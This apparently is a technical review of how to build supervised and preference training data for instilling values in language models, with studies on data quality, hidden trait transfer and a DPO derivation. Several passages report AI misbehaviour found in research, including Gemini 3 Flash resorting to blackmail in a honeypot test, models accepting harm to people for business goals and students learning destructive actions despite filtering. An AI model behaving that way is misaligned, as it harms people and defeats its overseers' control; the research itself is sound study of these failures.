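| Honeypot transcripts, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot transcripts, best added instruction | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | not given | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | not given | 19% |

Training on the difficult advice dataset worked as well as training on the largest honeypot dataset, with about 1/28 of the tokens. The model trained on difficult advice also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's broad automated audit. Leaving out the prompt rewrite made no clear difference, since 2% was within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewrite of the answers removed nearly all of the benefit.

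### Reasons, actions and what remains open

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action. The honeypot results support this fairly well. Both sets contained only good actions, and limiting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap. "Reasons" here means explanations the user can read, because the researchers turned off the model's private reasoning.

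The difficult-advice results are harder to interpret. The final rewrite may have changed the reasons given, but it may also have changed the length, the tone and the advice itself. To separate these effects, someone would have to cut the explanations from the rewritten answers, keep the advice, and train again. Without step 6, misbehaviour was 19%, even though the answers still came from a model with a helpful added instruction. A similar instruction had been enough to reach 3% with honeypot transcripts. Perhaps an instruction is enough when the training scenarios resemble the test, and less similar data has to explain the principle more fully, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test that.

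Khursheed and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. They compared three versions of their constitution: one with only rules, one that said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one that derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. The three trained models differed little in honesty or misbehaviour. But the reasons were in the constitution and not necessarily in the answers, and a later stage of training penalised answers that cited the rules when nobody had asked. The third version also gave odd reasons for being good, such as avoiding harm because America's lead in AI depends on trust, and each constitution had only one training run. The result should make a developer less confident that adding reasons to the constitution will help, but it barely weakens the case for putting them in the answers.

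These experiments don't show whether SFT or preference optimisation is better, because Kutasov and colleagues did not train on pairs. They mostly used SFT because it let them try many datasets quickly, and they mention that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. The answers from before and after step 6 could serve as preference pairs. Training one copy of the model on the rewritten answers and another on the pairs would have tested the two methods directly. The experiments do show that the quality of the answers can matter far more than their number. Anyone who compares the two methods using mediocre demonstrations may therefore be measuring the effect of those demonstrations rather than a difference between the methods.

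### Narrow prompts

A cluster of similar messages can teach a model to respond to the form of a question instead of its content. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd habits of Ai2's model Tülu 3 to its publicly released SFT data. About 250 messages in the data ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers correct the error. The trained model also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did invent. Only 220 of the 940,000 messages teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it, but it sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models as well. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset, and Tülu 3 sometimes answers an elaborately worded question about language with code.

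The same mistake would be easy to make with the cat. A teacher asked for scenarios about painful truths will put a painful truth in each one, so whenever an owner asks "Could I have done something differently?", the honest answer will be yes. The student could then tell someone whose cat died of a sudden clot, with no warning, that an earlier visit would have saved it. That would be false and cruel, and a stance test built from similar scenarios would not detect it.

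Murray and colleagues tested two remedies by training models on different mixtures of data. Removing the false-invention questions reduced the wrongful denials, and so did adding questions about real inventions with plain answers. In every case the models still corrected more than 90% of the false claims. In the cat example, the second remedy means adding conversations in which the owner could not have done anything and the answer says so.

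To find this fault in a sample, the developer can have a model list the features of each message and each answer, then count which message features occur with which answer features. Murray and colleagues do this on a large scale, with ten features for each message and ten for each answer. Two hundred conversations and a spreadsheet would be enough to notice that "asks about blame" nearly always goes with "answers yes".

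### Repeated phrasing

Teacher models also tend to repeat certain phrases. Kutasov and colleagues found that many of their generated system prompts began with "You are". Repetition does more harm in the answers, because SFT trains the student on every token of them. If most of the demonstrations open with "I'm so sorry", the student may open that way even when a user wants an opinion on a business plan.

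Some of the repetition comes from the developer's own instructions. The rewriting template in *Beyond Preferences* calls for short, clear answers, so a student trained on the results may learn brevity along with the principle. The constitution can also leak into the answers. In one of Khursheed and colleagues' training examples, a user asks for the creamiest cheese to put in chili, and the answer recommends cream cheese and mentions the cheeses on "my 'liked' list", which the user has never seen. An answer to the cat owner would have the same problem if it began "In keeping with my commitment to honesty".

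Sentence structure also carries over from teacher to student, even when the words vary. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, replaced each word with its part of speech and counted sequences of three to five tags. From these counts they correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher behind twelve public models that other groups had trained further. The patterns appeared during SFT and lasted through later preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, so a developer shouldn't rely on later training with preference pairs to remove them.

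The simplest check for repetition is to sort a few hundred answers by their first five words and read down the list. Counting part-of-speech sequences and comparing the counts with those from another model's answers to the same messages will find patterns that are harder to notice by eye. A search for "my principles", "my guidelines" and the constitution's own distinctive phrases should catch answers that mention or quote the constitution. More varied situations also reduce repetition. Maiya and colleagues got much more varied prose from a model in conversation with itself than from ten fixed prompts answered a thousand times each.

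### Habits that come from the teacher

A stronger teacher model can produce a weaker student. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) gave the same prompts to several teachers and trained a student on each set of answers. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the benchmark CL-bench but produced the weakest student, at 19.7. A middling teacher produced the best student, at 22.8. The students also learned to reason for roughly as long as their teachers did before answering. A model that excels at telling hard truths may therefore be a poor choice for writing the demonstrations, and the only way to find out is to train a student on a small batch from each candidate.

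Having a second teacher answer the same 200 messages easily reveals differences in length and tone, but other habits don't show in the text at all. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of the model Qwen3-32B, one that tended to accept a risk of harm to people to reach a business goal and one that tended to avoid it. Both then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. Nothing in the data concerned harmful requests.

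The students still picked up their teachers' leanings. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model from a different family, avoided harm in 52% of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28% after learning from the other teacher. Teachers built on a Mistral model had a much weaker effect, and almost none on Granite, so the leak depends on which teacher and student models are paired.

Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to about 2% of the tokens, those where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding those tokens from training closed 59% of the gap for Granite and 29% for a second student, Qwen2.5-7B. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect, and sometimes added the rewriter's own leanings.

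This is a problem for anyone who generates demonstrations with a system prompt. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes earlier research in which a teacher that was only instructed to hold a certain sentiment passed it on through a standard training set, even to other model families and after the whole set was paraphrased. Context distillation may partly work this way. A teacher prompted with the constitution might pass on more honesty than a reader could find in its answers, but it might also pass on excessive caution caused by the same prompt.

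Reading a sample won't expose such a leak, so the developer has to test the students for it. Two small copies trained on different teachers' answers to the same messages should behave alike on tests unrelated to the value, such as refusals of harmless requests. If they don't, the difference comes from the teachers. A comparison of SFT and preference optimisation should therefore use the same teacher for the demonstrations and the chosen answers.

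### Traits that survive filtering

Deleting the demonstrations that show an unwanted habit often does little to stop a model from learning it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models learned a preference for destructive actions from data that had been cleaned with a keyword filter. An extra check by a language model found only one more bad example in 1,200. Students trained without that example showed the preference at a mean rate of 41.8%, compared with 35.5% before, though results varied so much between runs that the rise means little.

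The most thorough investigation is an informal 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. The team took up the question because a preceding Google DeepMind post had found that Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT behaved very similarly to the finished models on a range of safety tests. SFT therefore seems to determine most of this behaviour, at least in Gemini. The result shows only that Google's later training changed little on those tests, not what preference pairs could have done in its place, so it doesn't establish that SFT is the better method.

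The team studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT. It expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, it doubts that the year is 2026, and it resorts to blackmail in a contrived honeypot test. To find the source of these traits, the team took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model without them, and collected Olmo's original answers along with a set each from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each of the four sets.

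Of the four sets of answers, only those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved the blackmail and the doubts about the date. Distress fell whenever the prompts changed, regardless of which teacher answered them. The team used these results to narrow down seven explanations for why filtering fails.

| Explanation | How the trait would survive a filter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses faint versions of the trait, and the student learns the strong version from them | Still possible |
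| Subliminal learning | Teacher and student share the same starting weights, so even unrelated text carries the trait | Unlikely, since the two Gemini models started from different weights |
| Persona from pretraining | The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what it had read about Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from SFT | The remaining answers suggest an assistant that would also have the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
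| Gaps in the prompts | No prompt covers the situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for dates and blackmail, possible for distress |
| Bad prompts | Certain prompts encourage the trait however good the answers are | Unlikely for dates and blackmail, possible for distress |
| Pretraining alone | No SFT data could remove the trait | Unlikely for dates and blackmail, since other teachers' answers removed them |

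The conclusion about subliminal learning covers only models with the same starting weights, because the team defined the term that way. But Tang and Yen's student models learned hidden leanings from teachers in other model families, so some signal of that kind could still be affecting Gemini.

A further experiment compared deleting examples with replacing them. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. The student doubted the date when the team used Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest, but not when they swapped the two. When they dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, the doubts remained almost as strong. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

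The blackmail result suggests why a filter can fail. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play whatever role a scenario offers. That inclination could also show in a story about pirates, which a filter for blackmail would let through. Using Gemini's answers to 89 prompts involving refusals, less than 1% of the data, also raised the blackmail rate. The team doesn't know which features of the text are responsible, and it tested only one student model in most of these experiments.

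Suppose the teacher model sometimes tells grieving owners that they could have done nothing to save their pet, and the developer deletes every such answer. This removes many of the conversations about dead pets, so the developer loses the chance to show the student a better reply. The teacher's excessive praise for weak essays stays in the set, because nobody recognised it as the same habit of telling people what they want to hear. The student may well learn that habit from the essay conversations and apply it to grieving owners.

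It is safer to keep the messages and replace the answers, preferably with those of a teacher that lacks the habit. Kutasov and colleagues found that rewriting the answers helped a great deal, while selecting good transcripts barely helped. A sample of the filtered data can't reveal this problem, because the filter has already removed everything that looks wrong, so the discarded conversations are more informative. If the filter threw out 40% of the messages about bereavement and 2% of those about cooking, the developer should check whether any good answers about bereavement are left.

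## Turning conversations into preference pairs

The demonstrations can serve as the chosen answers, so most of the work in making preference pairs is finding the rejected ones. The rejected answers need as much care as the demonstrations did, because preference training reinforces whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from them, whether or not the developer intended it.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, express this as a formula. If training ran to its ideal end point, DPO would give an answer $y$ to a message $x$ the probability

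$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the answer, and $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the answer's frequencies among the chosen and the rejected answers. The setting β, often between 0.03 and 0.1, controls how far the model moves from the reference. If condolences are equally common in both sets, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is 1 and training doesn't change how often the model offers them. If 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones are long, and the two sets differ in nothing else, the ratio for long answers is 1.5. A β of 0.1 raises this to the tenth power, which is about 58. Real training has a much smaller effect, but a mild imbalance in the pairs can still produce a strong tendency in the model.

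Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, deliberately produced such a habit using bold section headings. Their starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered the count to 1.1, while pairs with three headings in both answers left it close to the original 5.9. SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples, while DPO trained it to use more. If the chosen answers are only slightly franker than the rejected ones, DPO could similarly make a model far blunter than any answer in the data.

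### Where the rejected answer comes from

The easiest way to get a rejected answer is to have the student respond without seeing the constitution. Maiya and colleagues did this and used a teacher's in-character answer as the chosen one. Asked about the cat, the student might offer a sentence of sympathy, list four warning signs of a blocked bladder in bullet points, and advise the owner to act sooner with future pets. The chosen answer is gentler, but it also has no bullet points and follows the teacher's sentence rhythms. A model could therefore satisfy the training objective by dropping lists and imitating the teacher's style, without becoming gentler.

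An informal post, *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification*, shows that training on preference pairs can change more than the intended value. Its author trained GPT-4.1 on 350 pairs of answers, written with and without Maiya and colleagues' constitution for a candid assistant. On political questions, the original model tended to list pros and cons in bullet points, while the trained model wrote prose, took sides more readily and sounded grandiose. It also began to claim good motives without being asked, although the constitution's prompt had told the model not to comment on its character. The author didn't train an SFT version for comparison, so these effects may come from the constitution or the small dataset as much as from the use of pairs.

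Another option is to have the teacher write an answer that expresses the opposite value, as Bhatia and colleagues did with opposing stances in their controlled experiments. This guarantees a difference in the value, and since the same model writes both answers, their style can be much the same. But it takes some care. The frank answer to the cat owner has 57 words, while the false one ("there is nothing you could have done") has only 24, so a set of such pairs would teach length as well as honesty. A better rejected answer keeps the structure and changes the claim:

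"I'm so sorry about your cat. No, taking him to the vet earlier probably wouldn't have made a difference. A blocked bladder comes on very fast, and by the time you noticed anything, it was already too late to treat. You noticed he was uncomfortable because you were paying attention to him."

This has 53 words and the same tone. The honest answer still says "Yes" and the dishonest one "No", which is another reason to include owners who could not have done anything. A teacher that tends to avoid falsehoods may add a disclaimer when it writes one, and the student then learns to leave out disclaimers. If the opposite answer is so crude that the student would never have written it, the pair does little to correct the student's actual mistakes.

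A third method is to sample several answers from the student and have a judge rank them against the constitution. The best becomes the chosen answer and the worst the rejected one. Both come from the same model, so a difference in style between teacher and student can't reveal which answer was chosen. But if the judge tends to favour longer answers, the chosen answers will tend to be longer. The answer ranked last may also often be a refusal, such as "I can't give veterinary advice." Over thousands of pairs, the student could learn not to refuse at all, even when the constitution calls for it. And if the student is never frank with grieving owners, even the best of eight samples will be evasive. Pan and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which pairing the best sample with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

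The last source is the draft that the teacher wrote before the critique and rewrite. The evasive draft for the cat owner ("every cat is different") makes a good rejected answer because a well-meaning model could really make that mistake. The critique also records what the rewrite was supposed to change, which makes the pair easy to check. But rewriting also tends to add explanation and polish, and here it adds 24 words. If every chosen answer has been rewritten and no rejected one has, the student may learn the style of rewritten answers.

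### Measuring the value gap

The value gap is how far the two answers in a pair differ in the values they express. It is separate from the gap in quality, which most work on preference data measures. One answer can be clearer, better organised and more accurate than the other without being any more honest about the painful fact.

The stance test can measure it. The gap for pair $i$ is the difference between the two answers' "support" probabilities:

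$$g_i = p(\text{support} \mid x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) - p(\text{support} \mid x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})$$

For a value with two sides, such as telling hard truths kindly, the judge should score each side separately. The table shows these scores for the frank and gentle answer to the cat owner, paired with four possible rejected answers. The word counts are real, but the scores are invented.

| Rejected answer | Frankness gap | Kindness gap | Extra words in chosen answer |
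|---|---|---|---|
| Short falsehood ("there is nothing you could have done") | +0.93 | +0.05 | 33 |
| Falsehood with matching structure | +0.93 | +0.05 | 4 |
| Evasive draft | +0.70 | +0.10 | 24 |
| Harsh truth ("you should have gone on the first") | −0.03 | +0.80 | 41 |

A false rejected answer with the same structure as the chosen one trains frankness most cleanly, and only the harsh but true answer trains kindness strongly. A set with only the first three kinds would do almost nothing to keep the model gentle as it became franker. Mixing false and harsh rejected answers protects both frankness and kindness, provided the developer also evens out the answers' lengths.

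An average over the whole set doesn't show how the gap varies between pairs. A mean gap of 0.3 could come from a modest difference in every pair, or from a gap of 0.9 in a third of the pairs and none in the rest. The share of pairs with a gap near zero and the share where the gap has the wrong sign are also worth reporting.

A developer who uses a public dataset first has to find the pairs that involve the value. Bhatia and colleagues converted their test questions and each dataset's messages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and kept the messages with a similarity of at least 0.5 to a test question. They then used GPT-4o to classify the stance of the answers.

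### Audits of public preference sets

Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in the standard preference sets they examined often had nearly identical distributions of stances. If training on such a set changes a model's values only a little, that result is mostly evidence about the data rather than about preference optimisation.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the largest audit, examined five public preference datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. A separate reward model scored both answers in every pair. In all but the coding set, its scores matched the labelled order in only 70% to 80% of pairs.

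The reward model makes mistakes too, so the disagreement doesn't mean that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong. Its training data included UltraFeedback, which might be expected to make it agree with that set more often. A second reward model gave similar results, and the way the sets were built explains some of the disagreement. In UltraFeedback, both answers sometimes have the same score, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. In most HelpSteer pairs, the reward model rated the two answers about equally.

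Code-Preference-Pairs had clearer labels but a different fault. Its creator took working code, inserted bugs to make the rejected version, and put explanations only in the chosen version. In some pairs the reward model could find little difference, because the two programs did the same thing and the chosen one just had more comments. A model trained on these pairs can learn to write comments as well as to avoid bugs. Pairs built from the falsehood about the cat would have the same flaw if only the honest answers included explanations.

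Djuhera and colleagues also tested which pairs to keep. On a newer set, HelpSteer3, keeping only the pairs whose order the reward model confirmed raised a Llama model's average benchmark score by 0.7 points, while keeping only the pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered it by 1.1. Getting the order right therefore seems more important than finding extreme contrasts. They also combined checks on order, message quality and subject to build a mixture 30% smaller than TuluDPO, which gave all eight models they trained a higher average score.

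None of these scores measured values, and the datasets weren't made to teach values. Requests for information make up about half of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and mathematics and coding are also common. A developer who wants to instil a specific value will probably have to make new pairs.

### Contrast or a better chosen answer

A developer with limited money can spend it on improving the chosen answers or on making them contrast more clearly with the rejected ones. The evidence on which matters more is mixed.

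According to the delta learning hypothesis, a model can improve by learning from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than what it would write itself. Geng and colleagues tested this on a version of Ai2's Tülu 3 that had been through SFT but not preference training. They always took the chosen answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model half that size, so they didn't need a judge to compare the answers. The Tülu model's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same starting model on Ai2's own preference data, which used answers from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, had raised the average to 63.0.

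They then made 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen models of different sizes. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired answers grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the student's own, and hardly at all beyond that. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and even SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen gained less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter one. However, the student had already been through SFT on strong data, so it may have had little to gain from more.

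Geng and colleagues' mathematical argument rests on the intuition that, although a weak teacher and a weaker one both make errors, the step from the weaker to the less weak still points roughly towards the truth. They prove this for a simple classifier, under conditions that keep the teachers' errors from reinforcing the student's. The result did not always hold for language models. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model from the same family made the student worse, perhaps because training then lowered the probability of answers that were better than the student's own.

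Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They had a reward model grade five answers to each message and measured the results mainly with AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare answers with reference answers and corrects for length. When the best answer was always chosen, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the rejected answer ranged from the second best to the worst. When the worst answer was always rejected, improving the chosen answer raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5.

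Improving the chosen answer also widens the gap between it and the rejected answer, so they tested the two effects separately. Better chosen answers added 7 to 9 points when the gap was held constant, while a wider gap added about 1 point when the chosen answers were identical.

Part of the conflict may come from the tests. The improvement in chosen answers that raised scores by almost 11 points on AlpacaEval 2 raised them by only 3.4 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 1.1 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Geng and colleagues averaged over many tests like MMLU and GSM8K. Pan and colleagues' gaps between chosen and rejected answers may also all have been so large that widening them further made little difference, but this is hard to check because the two groups used different scales.

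Both results suggest that once the contrast is clear, making the rejected answer even worse helps little. The headings experiment is the closest evidence for values, and it favours contrast. But anyone can count headings, and it is less obvious what makes one answer wiser about grief than another. I expect the quality of the chosen answer to matter more for a value that takes judgment.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

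On-policy pairs consist of text that the student wrote, and off-policy pairs consist of text from other models or people. The argument for on-policy pairs is that they correct mistakes the student actually makes, in its own style, but they can't include an answer the student never writes. Some commenters on AI safety forums consider off-policy DPO simply bad, but the experimental results are more mixed.

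The strongest evidence for on-policy pairs comes from safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with DPO on the same 10,000 messages, varying only the source of the answers. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests and counted the replies to which GPT-4o gave the worst harm rating. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
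|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer over the student's | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Best and worst of the student's own, ranked by a reward model | 16% | 3% | 29% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of the GPT-4o pairs to style, which let the student tell the two sources apart without learning anything about safety. But nobody had checked that GPT-4o's answer was the safer one in each pair. Most of the improvement in the table appears when the answers are ranked, before the pairs become fully on-policy. The student's own answers have a further advantage in all six models, though it is small for some. The choice of source made almost no difference on tests of general ability, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

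Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the better source of training answers depends on the model being trained. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from training on its own answers and 3.1 from training on UltraFeedback's. Zephyr-7B, a weaker model, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from UltraFeedback's. Phi-2, weaker still, got worse when it trained on its own answers. They argue that a weak model needs varied examples of good answers before it can refine its own. In line with this, Zephyr scored 33.3 after training on UltraFeedback and then on its own answers, but only 19.2 after two rounds on its own answers.

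They also offer a simple test for choosing which answers to train on. For each message, a judge compares two of the student's answers with two from the off-policy set. If the off-policy answers win more often, the student should train on those, and otherwise on its own. The test was right in most cases but failed for Zephyr after it had trained for a round on its own answers. For a value such as frankness with grieving owners, the judge should apply the constitution, and the test then checks whether the student is already frank often enough to learn from its own answers.

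Mixing on-policy and off-policy data may also work. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of their data on-policy, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Geng and colleagues succeeded with entirely off-policy pairs, though both answers in each pair came from the same model family, which should have kept their styles similar. That similarity may matter more than whether the student wrote the answers, but none of these studies isolates its effect.

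Comparing DPO with SFT is nearly pointless if the chosen answers are fixed, the rejected ones come from the reference model, and β is 1. In that case $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula above, so the two cancel and leave the distribution of the chosen answers, which is also the target of SFT. Pan and colleagues show that something similar happens at small β if the student keeps writing new rejected answers during training. In their experiments, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 and SFT on the same chosen answers scored 35.8. If a developer builds pairs this way and finds no difference between the methods, the result may only reflect how the pairs were built.

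### Checks before training

The quickest check is how often the chosen answer is the longer one, which should be about half the time. If it is longer in 70% of pairs, a model can get 70% of them right by preferring length. Comparing average lengths can miss this imbalance, because a few very long rejected answers can offset many short ones. Pairs with balanced lengths can still be flawed. When Wang and colleagues matched average lengths in one of their mixed-source sets, harmful replies fell only from 51% to 49%, and removing stray formatting didn't help.

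A classifier can detect subtler differences. Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly and the student's own pairs much less well. The safest models were trained on sets that fell in between, where the answers differed enough for a model to learn from them but not so obviously that a simple rule could sort them.

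Their classifier could respond to content as well as style, and pairs meant to teach a value should differ partly in content. A classifier for style alone should use only features such as length, punctuation, list markers, opening words and sequences of parts of speech. The developer trains it on most of the pairs and tests it on the rest, where guessing would score 50%. The developer can also run the same pair-making process on messages where the value isn't at stake, such as requests for a soup recipe. If a classifier can still identify the answer that would have been chosen, it must be using something other than the value. A training loss that drops almost to zero in the first few steps, as it did with the GPT-4o pairs, is a sign of the same problem, but it appears only after training has begun.

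Finally, someone should read about 100 pairs in random order with the labels hidden, pick the answer in each that better fits the constitution, and briefly write down why. If the reader disagrees with a quarter of the labels, the set is about as reliable as the public ones. If the reader often gives reasons like "admits the vet could have helped", the pairs are probably teaching frankness, but if the reason is usually "better written", the developer should go back to the rejected answers.

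## What each training objective does to the model

SFT and DPO use different losses. A loss is a number computed from the model's probabilities, which training reduces step by step. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of each step.

### The SFT loss

Let $x$ be the user's message, $y$ an answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that one. The model with weights $\theta$ gives the whole answer the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the SFT loss over a set $D$ of demonstrations is

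$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The loss would reach zero only if the model gave every token of every demonstration a probability of 1.

All tokens have the same weight in this sum, but some change the model more than others. A model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. If the demonstration's token has probability $p$, the SFT gradient raises its score in proportion to $1-p$ and lowers the other tokens' scores in proportion to their own probabilities. Suppose that after "I'm so sorry about your cat." the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.05. The increase in the score of "Yes" is then proportional to 0.95, compared with only 0.02 for "cat", which had probability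 0.98. SFT therefore changes the model most where the demonstration departs from what the model would have written, which could equally be at the honest "Yes" or at one of the teacher's odd turns of phrase.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from two assumptions. One is the Bradley-Terry model, here applied to answers. Each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_w$ to the rejected answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference in their rewards:

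$$P(y_w \text{ over } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The other assumption is about the goal of training. The model $\pi$ should earn a high average reward without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

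The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model writes answers that the reference model would seldom write. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the goal can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$ and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

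This solution is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the same equation can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Both answers in a pair respond to the same message, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, and writing $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, gives the DPO loss:

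$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma(z)\right], \qquad z = \beta\left[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\right]$$

Here $\Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began.

The margin $z$ is β times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The reward no longer appears in the formula, and training only increases the margin.

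### How much each pair counts

For one demonstration and one pair, the gradients are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

A DPO step combines an SFT step on the chosen answer with a reversed SFT step on the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the model ranks it. It is 0.5 when the margin $z$ is 0, 0.31 when it is 0.8, and 0.69 when it is −0.8. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

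"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. The model being trained starts out identical to the reference model, so every pair begins with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, even if the model is much more likely to produce the false comfort in one pair and the honest answer in another.

The subtraction also cancels the gradient from any opening the two answers share. The frank reply to the cat owner and the falsehood with matching structure both begin with "I'm so sorry about your cat." The tokens and their context are identical, so their gradients cancel exactly, and the first tokens to affect the update are "Yes" and "No". SFT on the frank reply would also train the model on the condolence.

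### β and the pull of the reference model

In the derivation, a larger β penalises the model more for moving away from the reference model. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the better-rewarded answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. That is about 22,000 when β is 0.1 but only about 7 when β is 0.5. A larger β also means that a smaller change produces the same margin. Reaching a margin of 0.8 takes a relative change of 8 in log-probability when β is 0.1, but only 1.6 when β is 0.5.

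β also affects when the model learns. It multiplies the gradient, so a larger β makes the first pushes stronger, but the margin then grows faster and the weight $\sigma(-z)$ shrinks sooner. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, tracked this weight and found that it followed markedly different paths for different values of β. They then adjusted β during training to keep the weight near a target, which raised a Llama model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 19.2 to 22.7. A comparison that tries only one value of β may therefore say more about that setting than about DPO.

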